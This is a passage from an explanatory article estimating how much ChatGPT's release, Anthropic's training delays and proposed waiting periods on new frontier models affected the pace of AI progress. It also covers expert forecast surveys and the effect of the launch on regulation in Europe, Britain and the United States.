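Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they measure different things. A six-week delay is long compared with the gap between two competitors. But it slows progress very little if researchers keep their chips and go on experimenting with existing models, because the new model will include what they learned in the meantime when its training starts.

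About 6% of Anthropic's delay becomes a delay in capabilities. The same proportion of ChatGPT's 104 days would be about a week, near the bottom of Christiano's range. But the two cases are too different to apply the same proportion. Anthropic's delay doesn't change its funding or staff. A later ChatGPT would have barely affected research in progress, but it would have delayed a large influx of money and people across the whole industry. In 2022 the most advanced systems were also years away, which left more time for the loss of money to have an effect and for the industry to make up the loss.

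The same model gives much longer delays when a rule applies repeatedly. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is more than twice the 60-day wait because the wait applies to every new model, so many small losses add up, rather than compounding as Campos expected. Each loss is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

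These estimates answer different questions, so their sizes are not directly comparable:

| Source | Change to events | What moves | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | OpenAI does not release ChatGPT | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | OpenAI does not release ChatGPT | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Campos | Anthropic does not exist | Advanced AI | 3 to 5 months |
| LessWrong commenter | OpenAI does not bet on scaling and RLHF | Technology like ChatGPT's, and so AGI | 3 to 7 years |
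| Lifland | Anthropic delays one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Gould and Bostock | Companies wait 60 days before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The first four estimates are guesses, not outputs of a fitted model. They were written in comment threads within a year or so of the launch by four people who had thought hard about AI and worried about its risks. Investors or economists might have given quite different answers. The figures from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock come from explicit calculations, but nobody has yet been able to check the model behind them because it describes the future.

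### What AI researchers expected before and after

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers who had published at leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of the 738 people who replied in summer 2022 gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. In a new survey in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2,778 people replied and the date moved to 2047. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only about a year.

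Most of the 13-year change in the forecast could have come from people learning how capable AI already was, which is what Christiano thought the launch had revealed. The change therefore does not show that AI had sped up by 13 years.

Other answers in the surveys are also a reason for caution. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both years, the expected dates moved by only about one year on average. In 2023 the researchers gave a date of 2116 for the automation of every occupation, 69 years later than their date for machines being able to do every task. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the answers evidently depend a good deal on wording. The second survey also drew on more conferences, and it offers no way to separate ChatGPT's influence from GPT-4's.

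The surveys are still good evidence that expert opinion shifted sharply within about 14 months, after hardly changing for six years. The shift could have affected progress indirectly, since people who expect AI sooner are more likely to fund it or work on it. It could also have made people more willing to regulate AI.

### The effect on regulation

Karnofsky pointed out that a later launch would also have delayed politicians' attention to AI. He suspected that regulation depends more directly than research does on when the public gets excited. Research was already under way before ChatGPT, but few governments were thinking about language models. If regulation does slow AI down, the earlier political attention offsets some of the launch's accelerating effect.

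Suppose a launch 3.5 months later would have delayed political attention by the full 3.5 months. In the earlier examples, it would have delayed later capabilities by between 10 days and 1.6 months. Governments would then have had about two to three months less between becoming concerned and facing any given level of AI. By this measure, the early launch gave them slightly more time to prepare, even though it brought the technology forward.

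This argument is weaker if GPT-4 would have alarmed politicians in March 2023 almost as much without ChatGPT before it. That might have happened, and attention would then have come much less than 3.5 months late. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's record also suggested that the public scare may come at about the same stage of AI progress with or without an early launch, in which case the launch doesn't deserve credit for causing it. An early launch does speed up the race between companies, which is harmful.

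European regulation also began before the launch. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and member states agreed on a version that covered general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022. That was six days after ChatGPT came out, too soon for the agreement to have been a response to it. The launch had more influence on the stricter rules for large models that the European Parliament added in 2023, and probably on Britain's decision to found its AI Safety Institute that year.

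Habryka expected the launch to make regulation much harder to start, because both Microsoft and Google were now committed to AI. He also thought large companies would be less careful than the laboratories then leading the field. Another commenter replied that large companies often support rules that cost their smaller competitors more. Four years after the launch, Amodei was still offering only an "early outline" of possible American legislation for the most advanced models. If the main benefit of early attention was to be early regulation, most of that benefit had yet to arrive in the United States, where ChatGPT's launch did the most to speed up investment.
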